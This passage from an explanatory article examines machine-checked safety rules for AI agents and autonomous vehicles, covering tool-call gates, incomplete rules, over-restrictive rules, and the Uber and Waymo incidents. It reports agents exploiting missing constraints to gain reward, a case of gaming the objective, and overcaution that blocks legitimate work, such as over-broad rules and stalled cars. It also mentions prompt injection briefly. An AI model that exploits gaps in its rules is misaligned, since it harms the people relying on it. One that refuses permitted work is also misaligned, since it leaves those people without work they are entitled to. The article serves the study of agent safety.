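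Yu and colleagues caught the backwards rule with a replay test. Using recordings of an agent working without a gate, they counted how many calls each rule would have blocked in conversations where the agent completed its task. That rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it was correct and would have blocked none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the other.

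The test is cheap and needs no language model, but it has several limits:

- It needs recordings of an agent at work, which a company may not have before it launches one. One airline tool never appeared in a successful conversation, so the test said nothing about the rule on it.
- A completed task does not prove that every call was allowed. The airline's confirmation rule would have refused five of the six bookings in successful conversations, mostly because the agent had not obtained a fresh "yes".
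- A live agent might respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again, but a recording simply continues.
- It flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of the calls to a tool. The researchers chose this threshold knowing the telecom result, and no rule at the other two desks reached it.
- It counts refusals, so it can't reveal a rule that allows too much.

The test also missed a mistake in the basic-economy rule. The airline doesn't let customers change basic-economy flights, but it does let them upgrade the cabin on the same flights. One tool, `update_reservation_flights`, handles both, so the rule blocks upgrades too. The researchers found at least four legitimate upgrades that it would have blocked.

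Yu and colleagues had made the same mistake in a separate set of rules they wrote by hand to measure violations, which also blocked every use of that tool for basic-economy bookings. Ten of the 234 airline violations they counted were only cabin changes. Without those ten, the share of changes that broke a rule would be 63.5% instead of 66.3%. An independent set of rules is therefore a weak check if the people who write it connect clauses to tools in the same way.

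### What the gate changed

| Desk | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 changes (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 changes (6.9%) |

If one confirmation is allowed to cover several changes the agent announced together, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%.

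These rates depend on which clauses the hand-written rules cover. Measured against the original nine retail rules, the gate left violations in only 3.3% of changes. A review then found that those rules did not properly check two requirements, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Adding two rules to the hand-written set raised the figure to 6.9%, because the gate had no rule for either requirement.

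The airline agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the gate and 39.2% without it, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. The improvement in consistency is clearer, with the estimated chance of an agent succeeding at the same task three times in a row rising from 23.0% to 37.0%. At the retail desk, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

In the airline tests, τ²-bench mainly scores the final state of the records, so an agent can pass by doing nothing and usually fails if it makes a forbidden change. With the gate, a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, completed 46.8% of its 250 attempts, up from 22.8%. It made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change to any record. The gate clearly stopped harmful changes, but the results are weaker evidence that the agent could still do everything customers legitimately wanted.

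A gate can also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, because the gate checks each call regardless of why the agent made it.

### When the model writes the predicates too

NOMOS lets the model choose only from predicates that people have programmed. Wang and colleagues instead had OpenAI's o1 write rules in AgentSpec, their language of triggers, checks and responses, along with the Python functions behind those rules. They compared o1's rules with ones they had written themselves for three kinds of agent.

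| Agent | Rules written by the researchers | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs programs | Caught over 90% of risky programs | Caught 87.26% of risky cases |
| Simulated household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Simulated car | Prevented violations in 8 of 8 scenarios | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The researchers' rules did little harm to the robot's ordinary work: it completed 54.26% of safe tasks with the rules and 58.62% without them. The rules were less precise for the programming agent, where a person judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs to be harmless. The researchers had also written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so a perfect score for the robot does not show that the rules would stop hazards nobody had described.

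In the robot results for o1, the paper gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which conflicts with a recall of 70.96%. Because the paper counts a missed danger as a false negative, the more natural reading is that about 96% of the actions the rules blocked were dangerous, and that the rules missed about 29% of dangerous actions.

Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One was meant to stop the robot from putting a lighted candle in the wrong place, but it did not check whether the robot was holding a lighted candle. Another did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. For the programming agent, o1 tended to protect only the files named in its examples and leave similar ones exposed. For the car, it limited speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane.

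Other rules were too broad. One guideline said not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results", and o1 turned it into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. The researchers' own rule listed the objects that the robot may pour onto. The error is partly due to the guideline, which does not specify which results are unsafe, but a careful person would have asked.

These tests date from early 2025, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the conditions were fairly easy. For the programming agent and the robot, o1 saw a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and the researchers had derived the robot's ten guidelines from the same collection of cases.

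### A medical policy in Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated a longer policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with patient records. Another team had written the policy for an earlier experiment, drafting it with GPT-5.2 and extending it with STPA, and had programmed 23 of the rules by hand.

Mondl and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the rules in Cedar, a language Amazon released for writing access rules. A program then looked for errors in the code, contradictions, and rules that could never have any effect. A second language model judged whether the rules matched the meaning of the original text. Gemini revised the rules in response to both checks.

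Mondl and colleagues then applied the rules to recordings of agents at work. The rules blocked 253 of the 259 recordings in which an agent on an ordinary task tried to change a patient's record. The researchers take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten ones, but a rule that blocked every change would have blocked all 259.

Agents that already had the handwritten rules in place broke none of the 23 rules, yet the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 recordings in which these agents tried to change something. Either nearly all of these agents broke some other part of the policy, or the translation forbids too much. The study does not show which, because it did not test whether an agent could still do its job under the Cedar rules.

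Two rules fired 416 times each, more than any others. One requires the agent to restate who the patient is, and the other requires confirmation. The identical totals suggest that both fired on the same attempts, perhaps on every change. Cedar keeps no record of earlier steps, so it can't check whether the agent has met such a requirement unless the surrounding program supplies that information. If that program never records a confirmation, the confirmation rule blocks everything.

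Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may switch off protection that is too restrictive. They plan to add rules about the order of events and a memory of what the agent has done.

### A customer-service policy in Lean

Sankar and colleagues relied more on people to build LeanGuard, which uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted rules from the three τ²-bench policies, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the drafts by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of code. Unlike Cedar, LeanGuard keeps a history, so a rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it.

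The central proof shows that, for every possible policy and history, the program that checks each call allows it only if the policy's formal definition does. This rules out a class of bugs in the program, such as applying "since" incorrectly.

With the gate, agents made none of the calls that the rules forbid. The proof guarantees this result, so it is little evidence that the rules are good. The gate's effect on task completion is more informative. The five models completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% when the gate only refused calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining 1.8-point loss could be due to chance.

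The rules did not catch every mistake. A language model that reviewed the conversations against the original English policies flagged violations in 9.7% of those without the gate and 6.5% of those with the gate and hints. The researchers examined the 88 conversations behind the second figure and found that the reviewer was sometimes wrong. In other cases, the policy included a requirement that the rules left out, such as when to transfer a customer to a human. In a few, the gate had recorded a confirmation incorrectly, for example by dropping the customer's spending limit. The gate also refused 164 calls solely because of two rules that were stricter than the original policies.

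In a second benchmark, the researchers let agents read records but not change them. Attacks succeeded much less often, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The same proof applies to this read-only gate and to the more useful one.

### What a formal check does not establish

Sankar and colleagues say that the main limit of their proofs is that they do not catch errors or omissions in the translation from English. For example, one could write the airline's basic-economy rule in Lean and prove that the gate refuses every use of `update_reservation_flights` for a basic-economy booking. The proof would be correct, but customers could not buy the upgrades that the airline offers them.

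The checks in NOMOS and Cedar can show that a rule is able to take effect and does not contradict certain other rules, but the backwards telecom rule would pass both tests. To find the error, someone has to compare the rule with the original sentence or try it on cases where the right answer is known. A second language model can help with the comparison, as in the Cedar study, but it can also make mistakes. When Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 changes, it misclassified some 23-hour-old bookings as too old to cancel under the 24-hour rule.

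A proof also assumes that the recorded facts are true. If the gate records that a customer agreed to a change when she did not, a correct rule will still allow it.

Some clauses never become rules. Under the airline's policy, agents must list the details of a change before asking for confirmation. Yu and colleagues' rules check that the customer said yes but not that the agent listed the details, because a program cannot easily tell whether a message contains them all. Shang and colleagues suggest training a separate language model to judge such cases from the policy's text. Their model let a forbidden action through in about 8% of the conversations designed to cause one, compared with 13% to 15% when the agent policed itself. For clauses that a program can check, a correct rule would let no forbidden actions through.

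## What happens when the rules leave something out?

Even a perfectly translated rule covers only what its author thought of, so an agent can cause harm without breaking any rule. A driverless taxi illustrates three kinds of gap:

- *A hazard nobody listed.* The taxi has rules about hitting things but none about its doors. It stops beside a cycle lane, and a passenger opens a door in front of a cyclist.
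- *A variable nobody measures.* The taxi must slow down on ice, but it has no way to detect ice, so the rule never takes effect.
- *A situation the author did not have in mind.* The taxi must stop where it is if a sensor fails. This is sensible on a quiet street but dangerous on a railway crossing.

The door needs a new rule, and hazard analysis mainly helps with hazards of this kind. The ice needs a sensor, because another rule wouldn't help a taxi that can't detect ice. The stopping rule needs an exception.

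*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares gaps in an agent's rules to gaps in contracts between people, and treats them as fundamental rather than as the result of poor engineering. People cope with incomplete contracts because they also consider what their community thinks is wrong. A human taxi driver would check for cyclists before a passenger opens the door, even if the contract didn't mention doors. A controller trained only on fares isn't rewarded for checking. Language models have learned many such norms from text, so they may fill some gaps sensibly, but they also break rules they have read.

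### Why optimisation makes a gap worse

If the rules fail to forbid a dangerous action that earns a high reward, training steers the agent towards it. Such actions are likely to exist because taking a risk often saves time or money. Experts forbid the high-reward dangerous actions they know about, so any they missed are among the highest-reward actions still allowed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about how bad the outcome can get when an agent's objective is incomplete. They describe the world by L attributes that people want more of, only some of which are in the agent's objective. Resources are limited, so the agent cannot raise every attribute at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent keeps increasing the value of its objective as far as it can.

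The theorem has two main conditions:

1. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states that give people at least u is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
2. At least one attribute that the objective leaves out has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, the agent eventually drives people's utility down to u or below, however low u is. This holds for any continuous objective that increases with each attribute it includes.

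Suppose a cooling agent affects energy savings (x), temperature stability (y) and the condition of the chillers (z). Energy savings are worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ to people, and the same formula applies to y and z. Each further gain is therefore worth less than the one before, and each further loss does more harm. Resources limit the total, so x + y + z ≤ 4. The agent's objective counts only x and y, and the chillers start in excellent condition.

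| Energy savings (x) | Steady temperature (y) | Chillers (z) | Agent's score | Utility to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 1.75 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 1.88 | −13.13 |

The agent's score rises in every row. People also benefit at first, so a manager who checked after the first step would see a success. After that, the agent wears out the chillers for smaller and smaller gains.

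The theorem is about objectives, but it also has a consequence for safety rules. A hard rule that keeps z at 0 or above would stop the agent at the third row, where people are still better off than at the start. But the proof requires only one neglected attribute with a low minimum value, so if experts protected every attribute except that one, the agent could still sacrifice it.

The result does not apply in several situations:

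- Losses never outweigh gains. If people valued all three features at a constant rate, so that utility was x + y + z, it would stay at 4 in every row.
- The features do not compete. An agent that can save energy without wearing out the chillers has no reason to wear them out.
- The agent stops early. In the example, one step of optimisation does good.
- The agent leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged, or a person keeps updating its objective.

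Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these they put in the objective, optimisation eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

### What happens when researchers withhold a rule?

Several experiments from 2026 compare agents with and without a constraint. *MC-CPO* (2026) trained a simulated tutor that earned reward for student engagement. Without the safety constraint, the tutor earned 0.999, close to the maximum, and did what the constraint forbids in nearly every episode. With the constraint during training, violations fell to almost zero and the reward fell to 0.600. Leaving out the constraint therefore let the tutor gain about 0.4 more reward through behavior the constraint would have prevented.

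In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), agents learned to choose courses of action for air missions. An unconstrained agent learned fastest, but still broke the rules in 29.8% to 61.2% of missions at the end of training. An agent restricted to certified actions, with a small allowance for experiments, broke the rules in about 5% of missions while it was experimenting.

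The researchers chose tasks where the rule mattered, so these tests show what an agent does when breaking a rule earns it more reward, but not how often real gaps let an agent earn more.

*ActSafeGuard* (2026) tested with simulated robot arms whether agents pick up an unstated limit from good examples. It set position limits at the smallest and largest values in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration respected them. It then measured how often the trained robots stayed within the limits.

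| Task | Steps within the limits, π0.5 model | Steps within the limits, Fast-WAM model |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a pot | 83.59% | 15.12% |
| Place a shoe | 20.43% | 5.86% |

The limits only mark the range of what the demonstrators did, so crossing them was not necessarily dangerous. But if there had been a real hazard just outside that range, the examples alone would not have kept the robots away from it.

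*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) measures the effect of removing rules from a gate for agents that use tools. One tool in the tests reads a database, and another updates a project on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Both are harmless alone, but using one after the other can send private records to an outside service.

With the full rules, the gate correctly classified all 20 test scenarios, 14 of which were unsafe. Without the rules about combinations, it still judged every single-step scenario correctly but wrongly allowed four unsafe workflows.

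The researchers also had a language model make the decisions, with and without the rules. Without the rules, it mostly erred by being too cautious: it wrongly blocked four of the six safe scenarios and wrongly allowed one unsafe one. The set of scenarios is small, and the researchers designed it together with the rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence of performance on workflows they did not think of.

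A rule can also go missing partway through a job. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a case in which an operator asks an agent to plan how to undo a failed software release, but forbids it to carry out the plan on the live system. During long jobs, agents often condense earlier messages into a summary, and the summary can leave out such a ban. The agent took the same first two steps with and without the ban. The runs diverged at the third step, after a safety check had failed and a tool for the forbidden action had become available. Such cases illustrate how a rule can get lost, but they do not measure how often this happens.

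### A death in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

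The car's software predicted where an object would go from its recent movements and from a goal typical of its type. For example, it assigned vehicles the goal of continuing along their lane, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crossings. It could still predict that these pedestrians would cross, but only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

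| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movements, which would have helped it recognise that she was crossing. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres away when it first detected her. By my calculation, it could have stopped in about 40 metres without exceeding the software's braking limits.

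Fortune (2019) quotes an earlier report on the crash: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." This omission only partly explains the crash. In its final findings, the NTSB named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

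Other design choices also mattered. The software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It was not designed to brake at full force when doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk that its system might misjudge someone crossing away from a crosswalk. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The evidence therefore supports treating the omission in the design as one of several factors in the death.

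### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis entered closed freeway lanes several times in 2026. Waymo described the early incidents to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six incidents on 11 and 19 April, its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

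Waymo said that in the Bay Area incidents its software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Neither cause shows that Waymo had forgotten to forbid driving in closed lanes. The software could have had that rule but put avoiding other hazards ahead of it, or failed to apply it because it didn't recognise the construction zone.

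Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for a later recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. It also cited a car that tried to pass police slowing traffic on another freeway. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. The company said that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims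 Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Listing what is allowed

A *deny-list* blocks only the actions it names, so it permits any dangerous action the author forgot. An *allow-list* permits only the actions it names, so it blocks forgotten dangerous actions, but it also blocks every useful action the author forgot.

This drawback can be severe at first, as in the air-mission experiment, where the list of certified actions initially contained only standing down. The agent deferred in 85% to 86% of its first 1,000 missions, though agents without an enforcement layer also began cautiously and deferred in 61% to 86%. But in two of the scenarios, most runs of the constrained agents ended with only the reward for standing down.

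Someone also has to extend the list. The agent in that experiment was allowed uncertified attempts up to a limit, and its violations stayed close to that limit. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but in a hospital, experts would have to approve new actions by other means, which takes time.

An allow-list doesn't solve the problem of combinations either. The database tool and the GitHub tool could both be on it, and the agent could still leak private records by using them in sequence. The entries have to specify when each action is allowed, and the expert can miss a case there too.

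### Refusing when a fact is missing

A gate can block an action when a fact that the rule needs is missing, as NOMOS does with its preconditions. How well this works depends on how often the fact is missing and whether blocking the action is safe.

Ravindran and Deochake's tests show how more facts can help in deciding whether to admit a tool. The researchers applied a set of logical rules to eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, using more evidence each time. Each malicious tool kept the description of the tool it was based on but also did something harmful, such as sending files to a stranger.

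| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Plus a record of basic operations, such as opening files | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Plus effects observed in a test run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

When the rules relied only on the tools' descriptions, they rejected harmless tools as often as malicious ones. Adding a record of what the tools did removed those mistaken rejections without letting additional malicious tools through. So it seems better, where possible, to obtain the missing fact than to keep refusing.

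More evidence did not always help, because the source code revealed powerful but legitimate functions that made two harmless tools look dangerous. The rejection counts also understate how much the rules limited harmless tools. In the second and third rows, the rules admitted all eight harmless tools only with restrictions.

### Asking about effects that no rule mentions

An agent could also get a person's approval before changing anything its instructions don't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's objective correctly values the attributes it includes, and all other attributes stay fixed, any gain in the agent's score is also a gain for people.

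In the cooling example, this would prevent the agent from wearing out the chillers but leave it with nothing useful to do, because saving energy and keeping temperatures steadier both add wear. The agent would have to ask the manager whether some wear is acceptable. The manager should agree at first, when a small improvement in energy or temperature is worth 16 times as much as the same loss to the chillers. After the first step, it is worth only twice as much. The manager should stop the agent when all three features reach about 1.33, where utility peaks at 1.81.

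Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates of this kind can guarantee improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the agent might waste resources, the person can't guarantee a better outcome than they would get by switching it off immediately.

The person in their model can observe every attribute and knows how much each one matters, but cannot put them all into the agent's objective. A larger practical problem is that a real expert may not know that an effect is harmful, or may never see it. Asking experts therefore helps most with harms they would recognise once someone pointed them out.

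The agent also has to detect an effect before it can ask about it. Ravindran and Deochake's system compares a tool's description with what the tool does in a test run, and records differences such as an undeclared network connection. A gate could refer each difference to a person, but this would still miss effects that did not occur in the test run.

People who are asked to approve hundreds of harmless effects may stop reading the questions. The Uber crash shows the risk of relying on a person as a backup. The NTSB considered the operator's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The software also didn't alert her when it began its one-second delay. Asking someone a specific question before an action is probably safer than expecting them to watch for hours, but only if they have time to answer.

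### Revising rules after near misses

People sometimes discover a gap in the rules through a near miss, and sometimes through a death. After the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber changed its software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed, and to brake hard even when this would lessen a collision but not prevent it.

If people add a missing rule only after a problem appears, the agent first has to face the situation without that rule. A fleet can also repeat the same mistake quickly. Seven Waymo cars entered lanes under construction on a single day, before the company could review the problem and restrict freeway driving.

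A revision may also fail. Waymo's June update addressed how its cars recognize construction zones and prioritize them over other hazards, yet the cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. Waymo cars also passed stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of these violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix. The regulator is investigating whether the fix failed. Engineers therefore need to test a revised rule on new variations of the incident as well as the incident itself.

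People at the scene can sometimes supply a missing rule immediately. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter and must leave if already inside. This covers emergencies no programmer foresaw, but someone has to notice the danger and get the instruction to every car in time.

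## What happens when the rules forbid too much?

Engineers often add a rule after an accident. A new rule can only forbid more actions, so a long list of sensible rules may leave an agent with very little it can do.

If ten rules each independently block 5% of safe actions, about 60% of safe actions (0.95¹⁰) get past all ten, and at least one rule blocks the other 40%. The table shows the same calculation for longer lists, including one with 83 rules, the number of limits in the cooling trial.

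| Number of rules | Safe actions blocked if each rule wrongly blocks 1% | If each wrongly blocks 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 83 | 57% | 99% |

If ten rules each block 5% of safe actions, together they can block anywhere from 5%, if they all block the same actions, to 50%, if no two block the same one. A task with several steps is more likely to be blocked, because every step must get past the rules. If a booking takes five tool calls and each has an independent 60% chance of being allowed, all five are allowed only about 8% of the time.

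### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot that must stay clear of everyone's predicted path can be left with no permitted path of its own. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. They explain in their abstract that once a scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. fish60 (2010) copied the abstract onto a robotics blog in *Lab Meeting November 15, 2010*.

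Trautman and Krause argue that prediction errors have little to do with this problem. For example, two people might walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide, one of them 1 metre from the left wall and the other 2 metres from it. If the robot must keep its centre at least 0.8 metres from theirs, it can't pass between 0.2 and 1.8 metres from the left wall because of the first person, or between 1.2 and 2.8 metres because of the second. The strips that remain along the walls are too narrow for the robot, so it has no permitted way past, even if it predicts both paths perfectly.

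In a real corridor, both people would probably step aside. If each moved 35 centimetres towards the nearer wall, the robot could pass between them. But a planner that predicts people's paths without considering their reactions to the robot can't find this solution.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, therefore predicted everyone's path together, including the robot's:

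p(all paths) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(path₀) · p(path₁) · … · p(pathₙ)

Path₀ is the robot's, the other paths are people's, and Z scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor ψ makes near-collisions unlikely. For each pair of paths at each moment, it multiplies the probability by 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the effect is. The robot finds the most probable set of paths and follows its own path from that set. In the corridor, both people would step aside in the most probable set.

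The researchers tested this in 488 runs with several planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, their best version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version. People hardly noticed the original robot, so the researchers gave it arms, a head and a sun hat. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved.

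Later work suggests that prediction quality does matter. In *SICNav-Diffusion*, Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot and three people in a corridor 1.75 metres wide, using the same 500 scenes for each planner.

| How the robot predicts people's paths | Does its plan allow for their reactions? | Reached goal within 30 s | Freezing frequency, per second | Collision frequency, per second |
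|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly, with the new model | Yes | 100% | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| One person at a time | Yes | 98% | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| Jointly, with an older model | Yes | 97% | 0.43 | 0.007 |
| From current velocity | Yes | 95% | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| From current velocity | No | 97% | 0.55 | 0.018 |

Joint prediction with the new model roughly halved freezing compared with predicting one person at a time, and collisions stayed about the same. But the older joint model did no better than separate predictions, and a planner that allowed for people's reactions froze most often when its predictions were crude. The simulated people avoided collisions by the same method the planner assumed, which favours planners that allow for reactions.

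Real people were less cooperative in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), in which pairs built block towers in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove among them. The 80 participants, at two laboratories, did significantly less than the robot to avoid collisions. At the laboratory with the smaller robot, people on average moved towards a collision rather than away from one. They also reached around that robot to place their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck.

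Stratton and colleagues tried two joint models, and neither clearly beat simpler ones. The people and the robot together got more done when the robot ignored the people completely. But the robot's top speed was only 0.3 metres per second, and ignoring people would be far more dangerous at higher speeds.

A planner can also be too cautious when safe paths exist. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a robot that kept well away from people's future positions had no collisions in 300 trials. But it often waited for people to clear, so the share of trials in which it ran out of time rose from 7% to 59% as the crowd grew denser. A report that gave only the number of collisions would miss this problem.

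### Rules that leave no permitted action

A set of rules is *realizable* if, in every state the agent can reach, at least one action satisfies all of them. Realizability is stronger than consistency, which only requires that the agent can obey all the rules together in some situation.

Adding a rule to fill a gap can make a set of rules unrealizable. For example, an engineer might try to fix the taxi's rule about stopping when a sensor fails by adding a rule never to stop on a railway crossing. If a sensor then fails while the taxi is on a crossing, the taxi can't obey both rules.

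| Situation | "Stop if a sensor fails" allows | "Never stop on a crossing" allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, sensors working | Stop or drive | Stop or drive | Stop or drive |
| Street, sensor failed | Stop | Stop or drive | Stop |
| Crossing, sensors working | Stop or drive | Drive | Drive |
| Crossing, sensor failed | Stop | Drive | Nothing |

Each rule is sensible on its own, and the rules conflict in only one of the four situations. A test drive would almost certainly not reveal the conflict, because sensors rarely fail on crossings.

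A shield that works backwards from dead ends could avoid this one only by keeping the taxi off crossings altogether, since a sensor could fail at any moment. The better repair is an exception that lets the taxi drive clear of the crossing before it stops. An expert has to decide this, because the calculation can show that the rules conflict but not which rule should have the exception.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for such conflicts before the agent starts work. If φ(a,o,h) means that action a obeys every rule, given the observation o and the record h of earlier steps, the check asks whether

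for every o and h, there is an a such that φ(a,o,h) is true.

A program tries to prove this from the rules and a description of how the robot moves. If it fails, the designers have to change the rules. Earlier methods could guarantee the same thing only for finite numbers of states and actions, but this one allows distances and speeds to vary continuously.

Their test robot had to reach a target among obstacles without a map. Rules against collisions prevented crashes, but the robot sometimes moved back and forth until it ran out of time, so the researchers added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. To apply it, they grouped similar actions and had the shield store a fixed number of recent steps. The table shows how many of 500 test episodes reached a point where the rules allowed no action.

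| Steps remembered | 3 groups of actions | 5 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With three groups and a memory of 13 steps, the robot can soon use up every group in one place. With 30 groups and a memory of 100 steps, the robot reached no dead end in 500 episodes, but the check showed that one was still possible. Having no failures in 500 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

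Kim and colleagues then used settings that had passed the check. They also ran one of their trained agents without its distance sensor to test how well the shield worked with a dangerous driver.

| Rules applied to the agent without its sensor | Reached target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Against collisions | 40% | 0% |
| Against collisions and repetition | 47% | 1% |
| The same, choosing the permitted action closest to the agent's own | 69% | 1% |

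The few remaining collisions were with obstacles that the shield's sensor beams missed. The extra rule made the agent more useful, so adding rules does not always make an agent more cautious. The largest improvement came from changing the agent's choices as little as possible.

The check covers every state the designers can describe, including some the robot could never reach, so it may reject rules that would never fail in practice. It also assumes that the robot moves exactly as described.

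### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait until someone answers.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests that a backlog built up. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to state regulators that the requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

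Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they appear to have counted stops as cars.

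The city described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Other cars obstructed crews at two fires and held up public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

This is good evidence that a cautious procedure can create danger, but the city says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. One car obstructed firefighters at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably did not cause that incident. Nobody knows how many crashes the confirmation checks prevented.

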